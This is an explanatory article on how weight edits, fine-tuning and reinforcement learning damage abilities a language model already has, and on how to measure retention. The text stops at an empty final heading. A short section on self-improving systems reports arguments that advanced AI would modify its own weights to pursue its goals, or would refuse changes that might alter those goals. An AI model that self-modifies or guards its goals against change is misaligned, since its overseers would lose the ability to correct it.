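# Unintended damage from changing a trained neural network: weight edits, fine-tuning and self-modification

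## What it means to change a trained network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called its weights. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network does well on many examples. Afterwards, people often want to change the weights again because a fact has gone out of date, a customer needs a skill the network lacks, or the network gives answers its makers dislike. Such a change can also make the network lose an ability that whoever changed the weights did not mean to affect. This loss is called collateral damage.

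Most of the research concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers can rarely afford to start over with these models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers therefore keep changing the model they have, often by repeatedly training it further after release, and each round can cause new damage.

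### Weights, layers and training

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is older than the models now in use, but its design is public and fairly simple. *A Full Description of an LLM* (2025), an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes it step by step. The model has 405 billion weights, nearly all of them in a stack of 126 layers. The program first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of 16,384 numbers for each token. Each layer moves information between the tokens' lists, then puts each list through a separate calculation. The first step is called "attention", and it can use the words around "right" to add information about whether it concerns directions or opinions. The layer adds its results to the lists it received and passes the sums on. After the last layer, the program turns the final list into a probability for each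 of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. The whole calculation, from text to probabilities, is called a forward pass. It uses almost every weight for every token, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes about 810 trillion operations, or two per weight per token.

Suppose now that an invented firm, Varnel, has moved its headquarters from Lyon to Lille. Given the words "Varnel has its headquarters in", the model assigns Lyon a probability of 0.9 and Lille 0.02. Training needs a single number for how wrong this is, the loss, and for a language model that is usually the negative logarithm of the probability of the right token. Here it is −ln 0.02, about 3.9. If the model gave Lille a probability of one half, the loss would be about 0.7. For each weight, the training program works out how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. The full list of those answers is the gradient, and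 a gradient step moves the weights a small distance against it:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. (Real training programs use refinements of this rule, but the idea is the same.)

The formula includes only the loss on the examples at hand. If those are all sentences about Varnel, the step is calculated without regard to what the same weights do for French grammar or for other firms in Lyon. It may well disturb them, an effect that researchers call interference. An engineer can't avoid this by reading the weights. The supplement prints the first few dozen of the 16,384 numbers that Llama holds for the word "right" and says that nobody knows what they mean. That is a little too pessimistic as a general claim,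 since *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) describes the way language models store and retrieve facts as well understood. But an engineer who knows how a model usually retrieves a fact still does not know everything else that depends on the same weights.

The first and by far the longest stretch of training is pretraining, in which the model learns language, facts and some reasoning by predicting the next token over a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is any further training of the same weights on a smaller and more specific set of data. The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of training for its Olmo 3 model family. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and two much shorter stages of the same general kind, followed by supervised fine-tuning, tuning on pairs of better and worse answers,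 and reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-weight model, everything up to the end of pretraining took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors. The later stages took about 9 days, including repeat runs to find good settings.

### Three ways to change the weights

Someone who wants the model to say that Varnel's headquarters are in Lille can write the change directly into the weights, which is called knowledge editing. In the simplified picture that Palit and colleagues use, a fact is an entry in an associative memory. The subject and the question (Varnel, headquarters) form a key, and the model uses it to retrieve a value (Lyon). A person chooses the fact to change and one or a few grids of weights that seem to retrieve it, and a formula computes new weights for those grids so that the old key retrieves the new value (Lille). All other weights stay exactly the same. The method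 suits facts, but it is much harder to see what one would write for a skill such as solving competition mathematics, because nobody can state the skill as a key and a value.

In supervised fine-tuning, people or another model write questions and the answers they want, and gradient steps push the model towards reproducing those answers. Developers might, for instance, train a general model further on a large collection of radiological images. Normally nobody decides which weights should change, and most of them do. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared three published models before and after supervised fine-tuning and found that only 0.6, 2.8 and 18.8 per cent of the stored weights were unchanged.

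In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. For mathematics or code, the reward can come from a checker, which is a program that accepts or rejects the result. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and gradient steps make the accepted attempts more probable and the rejected ones less probable. People choose the problems and the checker, but the model produces the text it learns from, so each step starts from answers it already had some chance of giving. A supervised example can differ much more from anything the model would have written.

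Researchers have disagreed about how much of the network reinforcement learning alters. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, examined ten models (counting preference tuning as reinforcement learning) and reported that it changed only 5 to 30 per cent of the weights, spread across nearly every layer. Supervised fine-tuning changed 85 to 94 per cent. They suggested that this might be why reinforcement learning seems to preserve earlier abilities better. Zhu and colleagues thought the test for "unchanged" too crude for the number format. Using a better one, they found that reinforcement learning changed between 8 and 64 per cent of stored weights. In their cleanest comparison, which used a 14-billion-weight model that developers had trained on mathematics both ways, supervised fine-tuning changed 81.2 per cent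 of the weights and reinforcement learning changed 31.7 per cent.

The gap is real, but much of it comes from rounding. Developers commonly store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with so few digits that neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart. A change of less than half that distance is lost in rounding, and reinforcement learning makes many very small changes. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that single updates of a 30-billion-weight model changed about 0.6 per cent of the weights in bfloat16, but more than 99 per cent in the 32-bit copy that the training program keeps. In a coarser 8-bit format, the figure was under 0.07 per cent. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, making the small changes large enough to store, most of the previously unchanged weights began to change too.

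Rounding does not explain everything. Zhu and colleagues also took five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms, and compared which weights they had changed. In the layer they report, the overlap was 0.55 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The starting model therefore partly determines which weights change, regardless of what the trainer intended.

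The number of changed weights is a poor measure of damage. That number depends on the number format and the learning rate, and a few large changes in the wrong place could easily do more harm than billions of tiny ones. Finding out which abilities a model has lost requires testing them.

### What counts as collateral damage

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, split the outcome of fine-tuning into two measurements. Let $\theta_{\text{base}}$ be the weights before and $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ the weights after, and let $L(\theta, D)$ be the loss on a set of data $D$. The model has learned the new material if

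$$L(\theta_{\text{FT}}, D_{\text{new}}) < L(\theta_{\text{base}}, D_{\text{new}})$$

and it has suffered catastrophic forgetting, the severe form of collateral damage, if

$$L(\theta_{\text{FT}}, D_{\text{other}}) \gg L(\theta_{\text{base}}, D_{\text{other}})$$

where $D_{\text{other}}$ covers tasks outside the new material. The second quantity does not follow from the first. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights each to follow instructions. All four lost some general ability, and among runs that had reached the same loss on the new material, the ones with a higher learning rate had lost more.

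A lower score on old tasks does not by itself establish collateral damage, because the definition depends on what the person making the change intended. Developers sometimes want a model to lose an ability. They already filter dangerous knowledge out of training data, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, and the same aim can be pursued after training. If the model then fails at questions about growing a pathogen, the change has worked, but if it also fails at ordinary questions about vaccines, that is collateral damage. People could later disagree about which losses were intended, so it is better to write down the target before changing the weights.

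Unintended damage can also be confused with failure to learn. If the model still answers "Lyon" after training, the change has failed, but it may have harmed nothing. A run that barely changed the weights will pass every test of old abilities, but that should not count in its favor. An average over new and old tasks would not show whether a low score came from damage or from failure to learn.

The hardest case is an ability that a model still has but no longer shows. In the mild form, only the model's style has changed. A model that has learned to reply in one word will do badly on a test that gives marks for working, even if it can still do the sums. A model can also stop producing facts it still knows. Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a model on one task until it scored nearly 100 per cent, then trained it on a second.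 Within 150 steps, its score on the first task fell to about 10 per cent. To check whether the knowledge was gone, they briefly trained the model on half of the first task's data and tested it on the other half. Relearning one half cannot teach the model the answers to the other, so a high score there must come from knowledge it had kept. They concluded that the model had not really lost the knowledge, and called the drop "spurious forgetting".

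Palit and colleagues found cases in which the facts return without such help. They trained a small network on facts about invented people in two groups, A and B, whose answers came from separate lists. Then they trained it only on new people, whose answers came from B's list. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered without further training on A, and then declined slowly and permanently. On their account, the early steps shift the network's internal states for all the old facts towards the answers that the new facts have in common. This makes the network favour B's answers over A's, but preserves the differences between individual A facts. As the network later learns the new facts individually, the shared shift starts to interfere, and training reverses it. This depends on a normalisation step that fixes the overall size of the states, so a larger shared part leaves a smaller individual part.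 Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause the lasting loss. When the team subtracted the shared part, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

They then tried OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained model. When the new facts were about invented people, recall of old facts again collapsed and recovered. When they were about real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered and kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact. But removing a single direction from the change to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. So a model can still hold most of its old facts even when its recall declines steadily and the loss looks permanent. This evidence comes from one small model and concerns only facts, so lost skills may behave differently.

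Whether knowledge is hidden or gone makes no difference to a user who gets a wrong answer, but it matters to whoever has to repair the model. A few old examples may restore hidden knowledge, but they will not restore knowledge that training has erased. The distinction also matters when a developer tries to remove a dangerous ability, because the attempt has failed if the ability is only hidden.

### Self-improving systems

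Models themselves could one day face the same problem. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to improve themselves unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency, because better algorithms make almost any goal easier to reach, even winning at chess. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) adds that modifications last, so one that subtly altered the system's goals could, judged by its present goals, spoil everything it did from then on. The system would therefore have reason to understand itself in detail first. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, thinks the danger serious enough that many such systems would decline to improve themselves at all. Current models could not do what Omohundro recommends. Some can already make crude edits to their own weights, but *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another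 page from Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, says that AIs understand those weights about as well as humans understand human neurons, though it expects this to change. An agent that cannot fully read its own weights would run the risks its makers run now when they teach a model where Varnel has its headquarters. Both the agent and its makers would have to find out why changes spread, measure what the model can do, choose a method and check the result. Only then is it worth asking whether a system could safely do this to itself.

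## Why a change in one place affects the rest

Psychologists found out how severe interference could be in the late 1980s, when they were using small neural networks as models of human memory.

### The addition experiment

McCloskey and Cohen (1989) trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1 until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it only on the 17 that include a 2. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review, reports that accuracy on the first set fell from 100 to 20 per cent within five rounds of training on the second, to 1 per cent after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. The first rounds disrupted even the answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

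People forget too, but much more slowly. In a 1959 experiment, Barnes and Underwood had volunteers learn pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. The volunteers forgot the old pairs gradually. McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on a version of this task, and when people still recalled about half of the old pairs, the network recalled almost none. The network had enough capacity for both lists, because a network trained on them together learned both.

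Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned material when networks studied items one after another. None of the variants Ratcliff tried, including one with knowledge learned in advance, solved the problem.

French traced the forgetting to the single set of shared weights that makes these networks useful. Sharing weights lets a network apply what it has learned to examples it has never seen, but it also means that new training changes the weights that old answers depend on. Any memory has to take in new material without losing the old, and researchers call this conflict the stability–plasticity problem. Some early remedies reduced forgetting by keeping only a few units active at a time, so that the network's internal patterns overlapped less, but the networks then generalised less well.

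McRae and Hetherington (1993) found that when they first trained a network on random samples from a highly regular domain, later learning no longer caused catastrophic interference. French's explanation is that new items from such a domain resemble what the network already handles. Pretraining gives a language model far more preparation of this kind, which may be part of why it doesn't collapse as quickly as the addition network. It still forgets, though, so pretraining doesn't fully prevent interference.

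### Three answers in two dimensions

The mechanism is easiest to see in a layer small enough to work out by hand. Treat the layer as an associative memory in which each key has two numbers and each value is a single number, so that it needs only two weights. Its answer is the dot product of the weights and the key, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose it stores answers for three keys:

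$$k_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad k_2 = (0.6,\,0.8), \qquad k_3 = (0,\,1)$$

Say that $k_1$ stands for Varnel's headquarters, $k_2$ for another firm's headquarters and $k_3$ for something unrelated. An engineer wants to raise the answer for $k_1$ by one unit. The simplest way is to add $k_1$ itself to the weights. The answer for any other key then shifts by that key's dot product with $k_1$, which is 0.6 for $k_2$ and 0 for $k_3$. (In a layer with many outputs, the same recipe changes a whole grid of weights by the product of one column and one row, hence the name "rank-one update".)

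Now suppose the engineer has a test for $k_2$ and insists that its answer must not move. The update has to be at right angles to $k_2$, so it must lie along (0.8, −0.6). Dividing by 0.8 makes it large enough to move $k_1$ by the full unit:

$$\frac{(0.8,\,-0.6)}{0.8} = (1,\,-0.75)$$

The answer for $k_2$ now stays the same, but the answer for $k_3$ shifts by −0.75, and the update is 1.25 times as large as before. By protecting the answer on the list, the engineer has damaged one that was not on it and that the cruder edit would have left unchanged.

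Adding $k_3$ to the list doesn't help. An update that causes no shift for $k_2$ or $k_3$ would have to be at right angles to both, and in two dimensions the only such update is (0, 0), which changes nothing. The engineer can at best divide the shift between them. Of the updates that still make the edit, the one with the smallest total of squared shifts for $k_2$ and $k_3$ is about (1, −0.29).

| Update added to the weights | Shift for $k_1$ | Shift for $k_2$ | Shift for $k_3$ | Size of update |
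|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the simplest | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −0.75), spares $k_2$ | 1 | 0 | −0.75 | 1.25 |
| (1, −0.29), spreads the damage | 1 | 0.37 | −0.29 | 1.04 |

ROME, a standard method for editing facts, makes the same kind of compromise using statistics from many keys. Methods that protect stored facts by projection correspond to the middle row.

### More features than dimensions

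The engineer would have had no trouble if all the keys had been at right angles to one another. But a layer with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* such directions, and a network can do better by storing more features than that and letting them overlap, which is called superposition. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a curve in an image. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

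The overlap causes little interference in ordinary use, because rare features seldom occur together and the network's non-linear steps can filter out small errors. A large layer can also fit many more features than it has dimensions, since the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Rarity gives much less protection against an edit, because the changed weights apply to every input. After the simplest edit to $k_1$, the answer for $k_2$ is off by 0.6 even in a text that never mentions Varnel. In a layer that stored answers for the five directions of the pentagon, the same kind of edit to one would shift the answers for its two neighbours by 0.31 and for the other two by −0.81. More generally, if the other keys together span all of the layer's dimensions, any non-zero edit changes the answer for at least one of them. They usually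 do when there are more features than dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far their findings applied to real networks. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, went looking for overlap in 11 language models with up to 13 billion weights. They started from the formula behind ROME and similar methods. If an edit changes the answer for key $k_e$ by an amount $\delta$, the answer for another key $k_j$ changes by

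$$p(k_e, k_j)\,\delta, \qquad p(k_e, k_j) = \frac{k_e^{\top} C^{-1} k_j}{k_e^{\top} C^{-1} k_e}$$

where $C$ summarises how the stored keys are distributed. If $C$ is ignored (set to the identity matrix), $p$ comes out at 0.6 and 0 in the three-key example. If $C$ is calculated from the three keys, it comes out at 0.37 and −0.29, as in the last row of the table.

The team calculated $p$ for every pair among 128 facts and found overlap in every layer of every model. Most values were close to zero, and larger models in the same family generally had less overlap. But a few pairs overlapped almost completely. In the first layer of four models, $p$ for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky was above 0.95, and in one of them, GPT-J, it was 1.00. An edit to that layer that changes Mayakovsky's native language to French also changes Bukovsky's to French. Windows 8.1 and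 Mac OS X 10.1 also had a value of 1.00 in GPT-J. A low average overlap is therefore only weak evidence that a particular edit will leave other facts unchanged.

Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible result in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, using models whose knowledge they controlled. How much an edit disturbed a fact was closely related to how similar the model's internal vectors for the relations were, and to how densely the vectors for the answers were packed. Superposition also makes it hard to tell which facts an edit would disturb by reading the weights beforehand. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard interference in the weights as a central obstacle to explaining a whole model rather than its behaviour on one example.

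### Slope and curvature

Someone who fine-tunes a model doesn't choose a key, but a similar calculation applies. Let $g_A$ be the gradient of the loss on task A and $g_B$ the gradient of the loss on task B, both at the current weights. After one gradient step on A with learning rate $\eta$, the loss on B is approximately

$$L_B(\theta - \eta g_A) \approx L_B(\theta) \;-\; \eta\, g_A \cdot g_B \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_A^{\top} H_B\, g_A$$

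The gradient term, $-\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B$, depends on whether the two losses fall in similar directions. If the dot product is positive, a step that improves A also improves B. If it is negative, the step makes B worse, and if it is zero, the term has no effect on B.

The curvature term contains $H_B$, the Hessian, a table of numbers that describes how the slope of B's loss changes as the weights move. A model that has learned B well is near a minimum of B's loss, where the slope is almost zero. So $g_B$ is close to zero and the gradient term nearly vanishes, whatever task A is, which leaves the curvature term. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, write the damage as half the squared distance the weights move, times the curvature in the direction of the move. With a curvature of 100, a move of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5. With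 a curvature of 1, the same move raises it by 0.005. Doubling the distance quadruples the damage in either case.

With half the squared error as the loss, the three-key example fits this formula exactly, and the simplest edit is one gradient step with a learning rate of 1. If the answer for $k_2$ was right before the edit, the gradient of its loss was zero, and the edit raises that loss by ½ × 0.6² = 0.18, all from the curvature term. If the answer was instead 0.6 too low, the gradient term is −0.36 and the curvature term is still 0.18, so the edit corrects the answer and its loss falls from 0.18 to zero.

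The idea that forgetting depends on the shape of the valley goes back at least to French's review, which mentioned "weight cliffs", places where a small move would wreck earlier learning. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) argued that a wider valley for the first task means less forgetting. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the argument to language models. There, the gradient term accounts for adaptation to the new task, and the curvature term accounts for the loss of existing abilities.

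Most directions in a trained network are nearly flat, but training on a new task disproportionately changes the weights along the steep ones. In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that nearly 10 per cent of the change lay along the steepest 0.06 per cent of directions, and they estimate that this multiplied the forgetting about a thousandfold. Random changes of the same size did negligible harm to the old task. Estimates of the damage that included curvature followed the actual rise in loss, especially early in training, while estimates from the gradient term alone captured little of it and sometimes predicted an improvement.

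The pattern appeared even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences, so similar data can't be the whole explanation. Peng and colleagues attribute it to the weights learned on the old task, which pass on signals mainly along a few directions. The new task's gradients pass through the same layers, which pushes them towards the directions where changes damage the old task most. They derived this result for simplified networks without non-linear steps, where a single hidden layer was enough to produce the effect. Their experiments mostly used standard image data, so the thousandfold figure may not hold for language models.

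Watts and colleagues have more direct evidence from language models. If curvature causes the damage, pretraining a model into a flatter valley should reduce it. They tested this with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours flat regions by calculating each step from nearby weights where the loss is higher. In a model with 60 million weights, later fine-tuning on computer code raised the pretraining loss by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a conventionally trained model that had learned the code equally well. Before fine-tuning, the flatter models were no better than conventionally trained ones, and some were slightly worse. For OLMo-2 1B, using the method only late in training reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on mathematics by 31 per cent. Rofin and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which is common practice, makes the valley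 steeper and later forgetting worse.

An engineer can't simply calculate $H_B$ and avoid the steep directions, because for a model with a billion weights it would have a billion times a billion entries. Elastic weight consolidation, a method for limiting forgetting, therefore uses a substitute that takes less computation. *PLATE* (2026) notes that even the part of $H_B$ relevant to a restricted set of updates is hard to estimate reliably without data from the old task. The formula is also only an approximation for small weight changes, and a long fine-tuning run can move the weights too far for it to hold.

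### Overlap without damage

Changing shared weights doesn't always cause noticeable harm. Most of the overlaps that Hu and colleagues measured were small, and a small shift often changes no answer. If the probability of the right word falls from 0.90 to 0.88, for example, the model will still usually choose it. The argument about curvature also depends on the model having already learned the old task well. If it hasn't, the gradient term can be large, and training on one task can improve performance on another.

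Gains of this kind may be common. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned two models, with 3 and 4 billion weights, separately on each of seven tasks, then tested the 14 resulting models on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 55 rose by at least 3 percentage points, 30 fell by at least that much and 41 changed less. Some gains may reflect better-formatted answers more than better abilities. Despite the gains, 13 of the 14 models collapsed on at least one benchmark, which an average over all nine could easily have hidden.

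## Testing a model before and after a change

The score on a single benchmark can hide losses, just as an average over several benchmarks can, because questions the model newly gets right after the change offset those it newly gets wrong. To find these losses, a tester has to compare the old and new models' answers question by question.

### Setting up the comparison

The first step, before changing the weights, is to list the abilities to protect. The list should include both abilities close to the change and general ones. For the Varnel edit, recalling other firms' headquarters is close to the change, while arithmetic and French grammar are general. Abilities that the change is meant to remove go on a separate list.

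The tester then withholds some tests from whoever makes the change. An engineer who adjusts an update until it passes certain tests has fitted it to them, and it may still cause damage elsewhere, as it did in the three-key example. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) applied a strict version of this rule when they fine-tuned small Qwen models and tried to protect the models' old abilities. They held out four tasks and used none of those tasks' examples, answers, descriptions or scores to decide what to protect.

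Both models then answer the same questions, with the same wording, length limit and rule for picking out the final answer. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so both runs should also start from the same random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random choices. This doesn't remove all the noise, because once two answers differ by one word, the rest can diverge. Running the old model twice with different seeds shows roughly how many answers change by chance. On multiple-choice questions, Cho and colleagues avoided this randomness by taking the option with the lowest loss.

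Training involves chance too, so it is worth making the change more than once. In one of Cho and colleagues' learning-rate experiments, two runs that differed only in their random seed had gains on the new task at least 10 percentage points apart.

### Answers lost and answers gained

Each question now has one of four outcomes: right both times, wrong both times, lost (right before and wrong after) or gained (wrong before and right after). Retention is the share of the old model's right answers that survive:

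$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{right before and after}}{\text{right before}}$$

It can't be calculated from the two accuracy scores, which give only the difference between gains and losses.

Cho and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on 256 medical exam questions, then tested it on 512 questions from each of four held-out tasks covering science, common sense and arithmetic. Averaged over the tasks and two training runs, 3.56 per cent of answers changed from right to wrong and 3.61 per cent changed from wrong to right. Average accuracy therefore rose by 0.05 points, which gave no sign of the losses. On the three tasks where the original model had enough right answers to calculate retention, the fine-tuned model got an average of 5.7 per cent of those answers wrong. Accuracy on medical questions rose by 1.2 points.

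In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) had already argued for this kind of count, because learning one fact, such as the name of a US president, does not make up for forgetting another. They used 12 benchmarks to compare almost 30 models with the versions that developers had started from. Losses were mostly low to moderate, and smaller than earlier research on forgetting had suggested. Models trained to follow instructions lost the most on questions about culture and general knowledge, but improved substantially in mathematics.

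Multiple-choice tests add a complication, because a lucky guess that later goes wrong looks like forgetting. Harmon and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of the losses due to chance. If accuracy is $a_{\text{pre}}$ before the change and $a_{\text{post}}$ after it, and each question has $k$ options, the estimate is

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})$$

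The fraction is the share of questions that the old model got right by luck. If a model scores 70 per cent both times on four-option questions, this share is 10 per cent, and multiplying it by the 30 per cent error rate gives 3 per cent.

This is only a rough correction. Suppose the model knows the same 60 per cent of answers before and after the change, and guesses the rest afresh each time. Then 7.5 per cent of its answers will go from right to wrong even though it has forgotten nothing, and the formula removes only 3 of those 7.5 points. It removes too little because it gives lucky guesses the same chance of going wrong later as other right answers. But a real model often makes the same guess twice, and then the formula removes too much.

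A lost answer may also result from a change in format. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained on code gave a number when the test required the letter beside it, or put the answer inside a program. In a pilot run by Cho and colleagues, a smaller model's score on arithmetic word problems fell from 78 to 20 per cent. But the scoring program found no usable final number in 303 of the 512 new answers, up from 92 before, so the drop does not show how much arithmetic ability the model lost. The easiest way to catch format problems is to read a sample of the lost answers.

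### How many questions a test needs

The same counts determine how small a change the test can detect. If a share $\ell$ of answers is lost and a share $g$ is gained on $n$ questions, the standard error of the net change is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\ell + g - (g-\ell)^2}{n}}$$

With Cho and colleagues' rates and 512 questions, the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a real loss of one point. Pooling all four tasks gives 2,048 questions and a standard error of 0.6 points, which is still too large to detect a loss of half a point.

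To put half a point at two standard errors, the tester needs a standard error of 0.25 points:

$$n = \frac{0.0356 + 0.0361}{0.0025^2} \approx 11{,}500$$

Many benchmarks don't have that many questions. The number needed also grows with the share of answers that the change spoils or corrects. If it spoiled 10 per cent and corrected another 10 per cent, the tester would need about 32,000 questions for the same precision.

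Testing the two models on different questions would give a much less precise comparison. At an accuracy of 66 per cent, roughly the old model's average on these four tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points with 512 questions per model. The tester would need six times as many questions to match the precision of the paired test.

Losses are easier to detect when counted separately. At a rate of 3.56 per cent, about 18 of 512 answers are lost, with a standard error of about 4, so the number of losses is clearly above zero. Some of these losses may come from questions where two options were almost tied and a tiny shift changed the answer. None of these standard errors includes variation between training runs.

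### What each instrument misses

Benchmark accuracy is the measure closest to what users care about, but it covers only abilities that somebody has written a test for. It also does not detect shifts too small to change an answer.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token on ordinary text. It needs no answer key, and every token contributes to it. But the model predicts each token from the existing text rather than from its own output, so its errors don't affect later predictions. Low perplexity is therefore weak evidence that the model can still follow instructions or finish a calculation.

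KL divergence compares the old and new models' probabilities for the next token, whatever the right answer is:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_t p_{\text{old}}(t)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{old}}(t)}{p_{\text{new}}(t)}$$

Testers usually average the KL divergence between the original and changed models' next-token probabilities over randomly chosen contexts. KL divergence detects small shifts that don't change the answer, but it doesn't distinguish improvement from damage, and the average can hide a large change in a few contexts. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the probability of the likelier one falls from 0.90 to 0.88 in every context. The average KL divergence is about 0.002. It is also about 0.002 if that probability falls from 0.90 to 0.05 in one context out of every thousand and stays the same in the rest. A test with 20 random contexts would miss the larger drop 98 per cent of the time.

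In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) compared their own method for stopping models from reproducing memorised passages, OVE-MA, with an earlier one, REVS. They measured each edit in several ways and restored the original weights after each one. Besides using the usual measures, they collected other texts in which the correct next token was one that an edit might have suppressed. They kept only the cases that the original model had predicted correctly and counted how many the edited model got wrong.

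| Model and method | Wrong where an edited token was needed | KL divergence, random contexts | Change in loss, Wikipedia text | Change on HellaSwag, a common-sense test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B, OVE-MA (up to 20 updates) | 53.3% | 0.002 | +0.005 | −0.4 points |
| OLMo-7B, REVS | 4.1% | 0.0001 | +0.002 | 0.0 points |
| Llama 2 7B, OVE-MA (up to 20 updates) | 16.0% | 0.015 | +0.001 | 0.0 points |
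| Llama 2 7B, REVS | 12.4% | 1.06 | +0.87 | −5.4 points |

On OLMo-7B, OVE-MA spoiled more than half of the predictions that needed an edited token, but perplexity rose by only half a per cent and the benchmark score barely changed. On Llama 2, REVS came out slightly ahead on the targeted test, although it had more than doubled the model's perplexity. Some of REVS's settings were too large for Llama 2's vocabulary, but most of the increase remained after Hakimi and colleagues adjusted them. A tester would have needed the targeted test to detect the damage to OLMo-7B and a broad measure such as perplexity to detect most of the damage to Llama 2.

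People who edit facts in a model usually report a locality score, the share of unrelated questions on which the edited model still gives the expected answer. The score depends heavily on which questions they choose. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of questions for testing edits. One entry pairs an edit about whom Grete Stern married with a question about when a London clock tower was built. An edit could pass that test and still change facts about people with similar names, as happened with Mayakovsky and Bukovsky.

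The fair comparison for a changed model's answers is with the answers it gave before the change. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) reports that, by one measure, an unedited Llama 3 model scored 35.7 per cent on about half of a standard set and zero on the rest, even though no edit could have damaged it.

An edit can also fail despite a perfect locality score. GRACE, which stores edits in an added module, still had perfect locality after 1,000 edits, but in realistic tests the edited models gave the new answers only about 2 per cent of the time.

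### Tests that leak the answer

Many studies of editing test models only with a shortcut called teacher forcing, in which the test program supplies the correct preceding words at every step instead of letting the model write its own answer. Suppose the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model starts with "Marie". The program marks that word wrong but continues as if the model had written "Wilhelm". The model may then predict "Conrad" and "Röntgen" correctly and score two out of three, even though its own answer would have been about Marie Curie.

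Yang and colleagues tested six editing methods on three models. The average success rate on their new questions was about 96 per cent under the usual testing procedure but 39 per cent under realistic conditions. Scores on two older benchmarks also fell, from about 96 per cent to 44 and 56 per cent, so the new questions weren't the main reason for the drop.

They then tested Llama 3 8B, changing one condition at a time. When the model had to continue from its own words, the score for ROME fell from 93 to 85 per cent. The score for WISE, which keeps edits in a separate memory, fell from 84 to 59. The usual procedure also cuts off the model's answer at the length of the correct one, and this affected scores even more for four of the five methods they compared. When the model could continue until it stopped on its own, ROME's score fell from 78 to 56 per cent and WISE's from 48 to 11. One edited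 model correctly named Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, then kept repeating the name. The usual procedure would have cut off the repetition and counted the answer as correct.

These shortcuts also make collateral damage look smaller. After 1,000 edits, average locality on the three models was between 31 and 38 per cent by the usual procedure, and 21 or 22 per cent under realistic conditions. Hakimi and colleagues had a similar problem when looking for memorised passages. Teacher forcing identified 6,831 candidates in OLMo-7B, but the model reproduced only 634 of them when it had to write the text itself, in a test that also required a closer match. Some later work has changed its methods accordingly. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, uses answers that the model writes unaided as a core measure.

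### Comparing two releases

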